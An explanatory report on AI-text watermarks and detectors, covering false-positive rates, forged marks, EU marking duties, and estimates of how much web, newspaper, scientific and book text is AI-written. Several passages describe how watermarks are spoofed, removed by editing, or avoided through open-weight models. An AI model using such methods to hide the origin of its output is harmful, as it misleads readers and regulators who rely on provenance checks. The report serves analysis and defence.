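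Some keys produce too many false positives because human writing repeats common word sequences. If a key happens to make the words that often follow "the" green, ordinary English will contain too many green tokens. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on 12 collections of unmarked text at an advertised false-positive rate of 1%. On the worst collection, the real rate was above 1.5% for about 15% of green-list keys. The share was 4.5% for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, which they had to rebuild from a technical report.

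SynthID's more powerful detector gets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text. The threshold worked on text like the sample but failed on some other kinds. After calibration on ordinary web text, all 1,000 keys had false-positive rates above 1.5% on Python code, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the programs. Almost no keys exceeded 1.5% on about half of the 12 collections, and almost all did on the rest. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the deployed detectors have this weakness, or whether it would affect fiction.

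A slightly biased key is more likely to produce false positives on longer texts. If 26% of the tokens in ordinary English were green under some key instead of 25%, a human-written novel of 100,000 tokens would score z = 7.3, far above the cut-off. Counting each repeated pair of neighbouring tokens only once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A provider can also test keys before using one. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tried 50 keys for each configuration, kept the one that best matched theory, and checked its false-positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia articles.

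Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter threshold, which caps the average false-positive rate over all keys at 0.0025%. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a rate above 0.5%, because any more would push the average over that cap. The chance of drawing one of these bad keys plus the chance of a false alarm under a good key therefore stays within the advertised 1%. Under this rule, textGrain still caught 99.9% of watermarked 1,000-token passages. The rule does not work for SynthID's calibrated detector, because that detector has no theoretical error rate.

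### Forged marks

The more editing a watermark tolerates, the easier it is to misuse. Someone can take a marked text, change a figure or insert a "not", and leave the mark strong enough to suggest that the model wrote the altered statement. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. Feng and colleagues counter it by putting two marks in the same text. One depends on a short window of preceding text and tolerates edits, while the other depends on all the preceding text and breaks at the first change. If a detector finds the tolerant mark without the fragile one, it reports tampering. In tests on two small open models, the tampering detection rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than with the best single watermark.

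A genuine watermark can also mislead. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta had language models rephrase passages from books that people wrote long before computers existed, and watermark the output. A detector could reliably recognise the rephrased passages. Marks can also pass from one model to another, because a model trained on marked text may reproduce traces of the pattern. A detected mark is therefore good evidence that a watermarking model handled some version of the text, but much weaker evidence about who wrote it. In a study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) included how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for reliability.

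### Separate keys and downloadable models

A watermark test checks for only one provider's key. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini or ChatGPT, so a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. Checking a novel thoroughly would require a test from every provider. If ten providers' detectors each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of unmarked novels would be flagged by at least one.

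Models with downloadable weights leave a larger gap. The provider's software normally applies the watermark as the model picks each token, so people who run a model on their own computers can use software that doesn't apply one. GaussMark, one of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, hides the mark in the weights by adding a little random noise, which serves as the key. It caught 99.4% of 1,000-token passages at the ordinary threshold and 89.4% at the strict one. Unless the weights carry a mark like this, a seller of AI-written books can avoid watermarks by choosing an open model. Muse-Glimmer, whose abstracts Pangram mostly missed, is one such model, so the text that is hardest for detectors to recognise may also have no watermark.

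### The European duty to mark AI output

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. Very short text is exempt, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. The duty falls on the company that supplies the AI system, not on a novelist who uses it. Article 50(4) separately covers visible labels on some published text.

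The law doesn't prescribe a watermark. On 10 June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code, written by independent experts, adds no obligations to those in the Act but gives companies that sign it a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

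Providers of AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. Those that still don't now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. On 3 December, the day after the deadline, all 19 models on its list had text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Users objected strongly when Anthropic announced the watermark in August, mainly because they expected it to make code worse. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the public version of SynthID-Text lowered the share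 of correct programs by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was withholding it over concerns that people could tamper with it and that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance still mentioned watermarks only for images and audio. A month later, the company announced its text watermark, textGrain, for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Business customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere in the world, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

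TextGrain combines the random lists of the green-list scheme with a way of sampling that keeps the model's average probabilities unchanged. It limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up, which reduces repetitive answers but makes the watermark harder to detect, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's tests show editing can weaken the watermark. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

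Whether a book carries a watermark depends partly on which provider's model generated it. A novel that someone in Ohio generates with ChatGPT and sells on Amazon may have no watermark, while one generated with Claude should have one. Novels generated with ChatGPT before October 2026 have no watermark.

### Who can run the checks

Ordinary readers can't check text for these watermarks themselves. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic doesn't list publishers or booksellers among its examples. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. In late 2025, Google's text detector was open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers.

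These restrictions are consistent with the Code. According to the law firm PLMJ, signatories must generally offer a free tool for detecting marked content, but only specialists get access to less reliable checks, including watermark tests on free-form text. There is a case for limiting access, since a reader who gets a false alarm could do an author real harm, and an open detector would let people test edits until the mark disappeared. But it leaves the people the mark is supposed to inform unable to read it, as Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

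Outsiders can't verify what providers say about their watermarks. Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that identifies a user. That is true of the published method, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source by seeing which key matched, and no outside test could rule this out. An author who disputes a detection result also has to rely on the company that produced it. Providers must make their detectors work together from 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

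## How much of the web, the press and science is written with AI

Outside researchers can't run AI providers' watermark tests, so they use detectors or word frequencies to estimate how much text in large collections is AI-written.

### From flagged texts to a true share

In words, the formula behind the earlier estimate for 10,000 novels is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

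The numerator subtracts the flags that human texts would produce by mistake. The denominator is the difference between the rates at which the detector flags AI texts and human texts. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a collection, wrongly flags 1% of human texts and misses 5% of AI texts. The true share of AI texts is (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.94, or about 9.6%. If the collection has 10,000 pages, 957 of them are AI pages, and the detector flags 909 of these and misses 48. It also flags 90 of the 9,043 human pages, which is unfair to their writers. The detector is wrong about 138 pages in total, but the raw count is only 43 pages too high because the misses offset about half of the false flags.

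The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are. If the detector's real false-positive rate is 2%, the true share in this example is 8.6%. If it misses 25% of AI texts, perhaps because many people have switched to a new model, the true share is 12.2%. Sampling more pages doesn't fix a wrong error rate, because it affects the estimate equally at any sample size. False positives matter most where AI text is rare. If a detector flags 1.5% of a collection, the true share is about 0.5% with a false-positive rate of 1%, and zero with a rate of 1.5%.

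### Webpages

Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that archives publicly accessible webpages about once a month. In the July 2026 sample, the open version of Pangram found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of pages. It also flagged about 1% of the pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake, and the 10% figure is not corrected for such false positives. If the detector also misses about 5% of AI pages, correcting for both errors gives 9.6%, as in the example above.

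Many of the pages in any snapshot are years old, so the 10% figure understates how much new writing involves AI. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15% of pages have a date in their code, at most about 1,500 in a sample of 10,000, and Bestvater and colleagues warn that these are not a random subset. Dated pages are probably more often news stories and blog posts than shop or company pages. Both figures can hold for the whole web only if about 29% of all pages date from after ChatGPT's release (10 divided by 35). If more pages than that are new, AI text must be less common on the undated new pages than on the dated ones.

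Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, treated the month when the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old webpages, first saved a page as its month of publication. Their monthly samples run from August 2022 to May 2025, with a target of 10,000 addresses a month and no more than one page per site. They ran Pangram 3 on only the longest paragraph of each English page, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. The share of sites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text rose from zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35% by mid-2025.

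The two 35% figures cover different periods, so they agree less closely than they seem to. The Internet Archive figure describes sites that first appeared around May 2025, whereas the Common Crawl figure covers everything dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when few people published AI text. For the average over that whole period to be 35%, either the share in 2026 must be well above 35% or most dated pages in the sample must be recent. Both are possible. Allowing only one page per site also gives a hairdresser's homepage the same weight as a newspaper with a million articles.

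Graphite, a marketing agency, counts only articles and finds higher shares. Its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025) ran a detector from the software company Surfer on 43,000 English articles and reported that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of the articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of a set that GPT-4o wrote. At those rates, a flagged share of 50% corresponds to a true share of 48%, so the detector's errors alone could have produced the apparent crossover.

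Graphite replaced this count in May 2026 with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averages the results of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 55,400 articles. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-generated was 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of the older articles and missed, on average, no more than 2% of test articles by three recent models. Correcting for these errors changes the latest figure only from 49.9% to 49.6%.

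An article generally counts as AI-generated here if a detector attributes more than half of it to a model, but Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing. Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle AI drafts that people have rewritten. It included only pages with a tag that marks them as articles. Sites add this tag largely to help search engines, so the sample probably leans towards publishers who write for search traffic.

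In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough correction for detector errors. They ran Open Pangram on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, from January 2019 to August 2026, and Binoculars on the English ones. They treated every flag on a pre-2022 page as a false positive, which let them measure the error rate on the same kinds of pages they wanted to count. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English-only pages but 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, so Open Pangram's flags on pages from that period were almost certainly mistakes.

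After correction, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Continued growth is consistent with the plateau that Graphite found, because AI text accumulates on the web even when its share of new articles holds steady at half. But that steady share can't by itself explain why growth has sped up. Either people are publishing more pages, or AI text is spreading fastest on pages that aren't articles.

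Some evidence supports the second explanation. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all sites. The two least-connected tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021. People who mostly visit well-known sites therefore see less AI text than the overall share suggests.

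The difference between types of web address is large in both Common Crawl studies:

| Share of pages with signs of AI | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, first half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | 29.5% | 14.6% | 6.1% | 5.8% |

The .gov figure in the first row comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, and the detector flagged between 0.2% and 0.4% of .gov pages even before ChatGPT was released. The true share could easily be half or twice as large, though the ranking is much more reliable than the individual numbers.

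The gap between the rows is harder to explain. On English pages, the two studies found 10% and 33% a month apart, in the same archive and with the same main detector. Correcting for missed text explains only a little of the gap. If Open Pangram catches about 73% of AI text, as it did in tests on fully AI-generated English, the 10% becomes 12.6%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Together with failed downloads, this removed 42% of the archive. Even if none of the removed pages contained AI text, leaving them out would raise the 12.6% only to about 22%.

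Most of the rest probably comes from the cut-off. Bestvater and colleagues' cut-off flagged about 1% of old pages, while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, so the latter presumably also catches more of the pages that a model only lightly edited. The share of English webpages with AI text in mid-2026 therefore seems to lie between a tenth and a third, depending mostly on how much AI editing a page needs to be counted.

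Estimates for other languages are even less reliable. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 17% for pages with no English, but Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI texts in their non-English test set, and those texts came from models of about 2023. Their estimate divides the flagged share by this catch rate, which nearly triples it. If the detector catches half of today's non-English AI text, the estimate falls to roughly 12%.

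### American newspapers

Newspaper articles have known dates and publishers, which makes them easier to count than webpages. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The detector Pangram classified 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 4.0% as a mixture of human and AI passages, or about 9.1% in total. The sample includes only newspapers with working news feeds, so it excludes print-only titles and many others.

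The use of AI varies between newspapers and subjects. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate, at 28%, and science and technology articles had a rate of 16%, while articles on war and on crime were around 4 to 5%. The newspaper chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst and Nash Holdings were below 1%. Articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, had a rate of 31%. To test whether machine translation was setting off the detector, Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles with GPT-4.1. The translations mostly got lower AI scores than the originals, so translation probably doesn't explain the high rate.

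They also collected 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 pieces from before December 2022, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. By the summer of 2025 it flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.71% of the other articles in the same papers:

| Share flagged, June to September 2025 | Opinion pieces | Other articles |
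|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| *New York Times* | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Correcting for a false-positive rate of 0.1% widens the relative gap, because it removes a noticeable part of the 0.71% for news articles but very little of the 4.56% for opinion pieces. Guest writers account for most of the difference. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while regular columnists had rates near zero. Guests write outside the newsroom, and an assistant or public relations office may have drafted their articles. Pangram classified about 87% of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, meaning that it judged at least some passages to be human-written.

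Readers are seldom told when a newspaper article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from 200 different newspapers by hand and found that only seven of the writers had disclosed using AI and that 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. They also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written, and found at least one made-up claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second.

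Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 that it had labeled human-written. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the human ones but only 78.4% of the AI ones, a gap they attribute to the different ways the two companies treat mixed text. If GPTZero were right in every disputed case, and the same rates held for all 186,507 articles, the AI share would fall only from 9.1% to about 8.6% (0.091 × 0.784 + 0.909 × 0.016), because disagreements in the two directions partly offset each other. This estimate is rough, since it depends on just eight articles that GPTZero flagged and Pangram didn't.

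### Scientific papers

For scientific papers, researchers have a way to measure AI use without any detector. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic. Those studies compared the number of people who died with the number that earlier years would have led one to expect. Kobak and colleagues did the same with words, using the 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers:

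1. For each word and each year, they computed the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once.
2. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. This gave q, the share to expect if nothing had changed. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.
3. They subtracted the expected share from the actual one, p. The difference, δ = p − q, is the word's excess.

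The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted (δ = 0.052). Suppose, with invented totals, that the trend predicted the word in 400 of every 1,000 abstracts and 452 actually contained it. If the trend is right, a model must have put the word into at least 52 of them. The same reasoning applies to any word, because each abstract counts only once however often the word appears in it.

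The real share of abstracts that went through a model is almost certainly higher, since many of them don't contain "potential" or would have contained it anyway. We can estimate how much higher by treating the word as a very crude detector. Its false-positive rate is the share of human abstracts that contain the word, 40% in the invented example. Its catch rate is the share of model-processed abstracts that contain it, which nobody knows. If the catch rate were 60%, the correction formula would give 0.052 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 26%. Kobak and colleagues avoid guessing the catch rate and report only the minimum.

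"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but it had been so rare that its excess was still small. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of ten common words, including "across", "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave an excess of 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. They estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 were written with AI, or about 200,000 papers a year. For comparison, four words about COVID had an excess of 6.9% at their peak in 2021.

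The new words of the pandemic were nearly all nouns tied to the subject, such as "remdesivir", while those of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives of style, which a new research topic would not easily explain. The minimum share of papers written with AI was about 5% for Britain and Australia, 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. These gaps may partly reflect who removes the giveaway words, since the count misses a paper if a native English speaker has deleted words like "delves" from a chatbot's draft.

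The method assumes that word use would have followed the straight line if nobody had used AI to write abstracts. If scientists started to write "crucial" more often on their own, or picked it up from chatbots, the excess would include abstracts that no model touched. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) checks for this kind of error using abstracts from 2022. Models can have written very few of these, so any excess there comes from new topics, formatting or other causes. The check can't detect later changes in people's own habits, though Kobak and colleagues expect these changes to be much smaller and slower.

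Newer estimates are far higher, but a December 2025 comparison of published figures still put the share of 2024 papers with signs of AI at around 10% or slightly more (*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, 2025).

The highest estimate it compares is 22%, for computer science preprints. By contrast, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers showed such signs in 2024, and that almost 90% of full papers did by the end of December 2025. It also cites an estimate of 57% for 2025, based on the number of marker words per 1,000 words.

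The 13.5% and 90% estimates measure different things. The first is a minimum for abstracts in 2024, while the second is an estimate of the full share for whole papers a year later. A whole paper gives its authors many more places to use a model than a 200-word abstract does, and most papers have several authors, only one of whom needs to have used a chatbot. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of researchers said they used language models for writing assistance, so 90% of papers is not implausible. But the estimate relies on a guess at how scientists would have written in 2025 without language models, and that guess gets harder to check every year. A paper may also show signs of assistance when a model polished only a few sentences, so the figure doesn't mean that models wrote 90% of the prose.

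### How much depends on one company's detector

The Common Crawl estimate by Bestvater and colleagues, the Internet Archive study and the newspaper study all used Pangram's detector. If Pangram fails to detect text from some AI model, as version 3.3.2 did with Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, all three estimates will miss that text too. If writers switch to such a model before Pangram can detect it, all three estimates would fall, which would look like a real decline in AI writing.

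Checking one Pangram detector against another does little to reveal the errors they share. When Visokay and colleagues ran two of them on a set of AI texts, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught. They therefore left Pangram 4 out of their estimate and used Binoculars as the independent second detector. But their model implies that, on real webpages, Binoculars flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so their 24% estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

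Some of these studies also have financial ties to Pangram. Two researchers on the newspaper study run the company, and it gave Dolezal and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues free use of its detector. Both groups say the company had no influence on their research, and Dolezal and colleagues applied for this grant only after comparing four detectors and choosing Pangram. Jabarian and Imas also found Pangram the most accurate, and their study is a better reason to trust its low false-positive rate than anything the company has published.

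Some of the results don't depend on Pangram. Kobak and colleagues used no detector, and Graphite's first count used only Surfer's. In Graphite's second count, GPTZero and Copyleaks showed much the same rise and plateau as Pangram. GPTZero's verdicts on the newspaper articles also support a share of around 9%, though only from a sample of 1,000. For webpages in general, the best evidence that doesn't depend on Pangram is the growing number of em dashes and stock phrases that Bestvater and colleagues counted, which confirms the direction of the trend but isn't enough to estimate a percentage.

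## How many new books are written with AI

Pangram flagged AI text in the previews of more than half of the English-language e-books that came out on Amazon in 2025. When other researchers used it on self-published novels that were selling, it found a substantial amount of AI text in only a fifth. The researchers counted different books in different ways, so the two results conflict much less than they seem to.

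### New e-books on Amazon

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses Amazon search results to count new books, because nobody keeps a complete list. For each month from 2020 to 2025, Reimers and Waldfogel searched for new English-language e-books in each of Amazon's 30 categories and recorded the number of results. Amazon rounds these totals, the largest to the nearest 10,000, so they counted the seven biggest categories by subcategory. New releases stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025.

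To find out how many of these books contained AI text, they drew 48,193 at random and ran 1,000 words from each book's free preview through Pangram. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified the whole passage as human. This strict rule made little difference, because Pangram classified only 5% of the passages as a mixture of human and AI text.

The AI share stayed near zero through 2022. It reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. Those figures are levels that a rising line reached in the course of each year, so the yearly averages are lower:

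| Year | New e-books | AI share, detected | AI share, implied by growth | Books with no AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0% | – | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% | 1.45 million |

The implied share can be calculated without a detector, so it provides a check on the detected share. If people had kept publishing books without AI at the 2022 rate, and every additional book were an AI book, the AI share in 2025 would be (3.08 − 1.29) / 3.08, or 58%. The detected and implied shares differ by no more than about five percentage points in any year. This is valuable evidence that Pangram, which so many estimates depend on, isn't badly wrong about books.

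The check assumes that human output stayed at its 2022 level, which may not be true. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who started before ChatGPT have published more since 2024 than they did before. The number of books with no detected AI text was about 167,000 higher in 2025 than in 2022. These extra books could be human-written, or they could be AI books that Pangram missed. If all of them were AI books, Pangram's miss rate would be about 9%.

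The match is looser within single categories. Travel had the highest AI share, and its busiest month in 2025 brought 9.1 times as many new books as its busiest month in 2022. Sports, self-help and computing also had high AI shares and grew between 4.5-fold and 6.9-fold, while literature and fiction, with a low AI share, grew 1.3-fold. But business books had the third-highest AI share and grew only 1.6-fold, which suggests that AI books there partly replaced books people would otherwise have written. Romance grew 3.1-fold with one of the lowest AI shares. Either romance writers published far more of their own work, or many romances contain AI text that a 1,000-word preview doesn't show.

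Much of the AI text comes from new authors. In a separate sample from eight subcategories, including romantasy, economics and world history, Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in more than 40% of recent books by authors who first published after 2022. The share was about 10% for authors who already had books out, and lower still for those whose earlier books had done well. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes one man with 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, who tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows.

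The share of titles with AI text overstates how much of it people read. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales, adjusted for how long each book had been out. Books with detected AI text had 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Most of the gap seems to come from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. Among books by the same author, those with AI text had about 30 to 35% fewer ratings than those without. The overall gap has been narrowing since 2023.

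### Why counts of new titles disagree

The best-known figures for American book output come from Bowker, the company that issues ISBNs, the identifying numbers under most books' barcodes, in the United States. Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) reported its latest totals, which look quite different from Amazon's (all figures in millions):

| Year | New e-books on Amazon | Self-published, by ISBN | Traditionally published, by ISBN |
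|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 1.76 | 2.64 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | 1.84 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| 2025 | 3.08 | 3.53 | 0.64 |

Amazon's total more than doubled over these three years, but the number of self-published ISBNs rose by only 43.5%. Bowker's self-published total fell in 2024 while Amazon's kept rising. Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that there was no wave of AI books in either ISBNs or copyright registrations, and that the growth was largely confined to digital books on Amazon. That was a fair reading of the data to 2024, but self-published ISBNs rose by 38.7% in 2025.

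The two counts measure different things. Each format of a book needs its own ISBN, so a novel in hardback, paperback and e-book can add three to Bowker's total. A Kindle e-book doesn't need an ISBN because Amazon gives it its own identifier. Publishers Weekly's *Self-published ISBNs hit 786,935 in 2016* noted that Bowker's count left out e-books from Amazon's self-publishing service for this reason. Jane Friedman's *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US* says the same of the newest figure and concludes that the true number of new books is higher.

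Multiplying Bowker's four million by the 53% that Pangram detected on Amazon would not give the number of AI books, because some of the four million are second and third editions of the same text and others contain little prose for a model to write. For example, 354,684 of the self-published titles in 2025 were in games and activities.

Bowker's figures offer some independent support for the pattern on Amazon. Travel, the Amazon category with the highest AI share, was among the five largest self-published genres in 2025, with 246,615 titles. Those five genres and self-help accounted for more than half of the year's growth. A Bowker manager attributed the growth to new tools that help authors write, publish and market books, and to the ease of releasing one title in several formats.

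### Novels that people buy

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only self-published genre fiction. They started with e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026 and removed those with almost no sales, meaning titles whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million. From the rest they drew 15,000 at random, in proportion to the size of each genre, and 14,419 of these had usable sales data. About 60% were romances of some kind.

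They then got the full text of each novel, by buying it, borrowing it from a library or asking the author, and ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter. One large publisher supplied daily sales figures. The table shows how books, early sales and early revenue divide among the three bands. Early sales include pre-orders and sales in the first 90 days after release.

| Share of the novel's windows flagged | Books | Sales | Revenue | Best-selling 5% of books |
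|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("no AI text") | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The choice of 25% as the cut-off has a limited effect on the results. The "substantial" band would hold 24.9% of the novels with a cut-off of 10% and 15.0% with a cut-off of 50%. At every cut-off tested, the band's share of sales was smaller than its share of titles.

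Novels with substantial AI text made up almost none of the sales in the sample in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked at the 25 top-ranked novels in each genre each week. Novels with light or substantial AI text held almost none of these places at first and roughly 40% by mid-2026. The most successful novel with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000.

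The top 25 here are the best-ranked novels in the sample, which leaves out nearly all traditionally published fiction and every book released before 2023. A novel in this top 25 could therefore be well down Amazon's own bestseller list, so changes in the top-25 figures over time are more informative than the figures themselves.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books are diluting the market, because the number of books grew much faster than the money readers spent. The catalogue of released novels grew 38.3-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is a running total that starts from one quarter's releases. It would have grown 13-fold over 13 quarters even if the number of releases per quarter had stayed the same.

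Their comparison of early revenue is stronger because it covers the first 90 days after release for every novel. Among novels with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and spread least. This fits the dilution argument, although genres differ in many other ways that could affect earnings.

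Reimers and Waldfogel reach a more positive conclusion, but they look at readers instead of authors. They estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond the price they pay, by about 7% in 2025. Both findings can be true, because readers gain from a wider choice of cheap books even if the typical book earns less.

### From 60% to 20%

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the periods they cover. The economists' 60% is for the later months of 2025, while the 20% is an average over more than three years. Across all the e-books from 2023 to 2025, about 2.6 million out of 6.7 million were AI books, or about 40%.

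The cut-offs also differ. The economists counted any detected AI text, while the 20% includes only novels with more than a quarter of their windows flagged. If we count every novel with at least one flagged window, the share of AI novels rises to 37%, close to the economists' 40%.

That match is mostly a coincidence, though, because the economists tested only a 1,000-word preview of each book. In an 80,000-word novel, that is about three of the 250 windows. If a model wrote ten of the 250, scattered at random, the chance that at least one falls in the preview is about 12%, so the economists would usually have counted the novel as human-written. If a model wrote half the windows, the chance is 88%.

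The published results at the various cut-offs suggest that a preview test of three windows from each novel would have flagged about 22% of the novels, if the flagged windows are scattered at random. This estimate is crude, since a model may have written only certain chapters or only the opening. Still, comparing 22% with 40% is fairer than comparing 20% with 60%.

The remaining difference probably comes from which books were sampled. The economists included travel guides, cookbooks and business manuals, where they found the most AI text, and they found less in fiction. They also included books that nobody buys. The sample of novels left those out, which probably removed proportionally more AI books than human ones, because AI books collect few ratings. A reader is therefore much more likely to come across AI text among Amazon's new travel guides than among romances that already have some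 sales.

### Human novels in the "light" band

A detector that almost never errs on a single passage can still make a mistake somewhere in a whole novel. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.04% of human-written windows (one in 2,500), a purely human novel of 250 windows has a 90.5% chance (0.9996²⁵⁰) of getting no flags. The other 9.5% of such novels would have at least one false flag, which is enough to put them in the "light" band.

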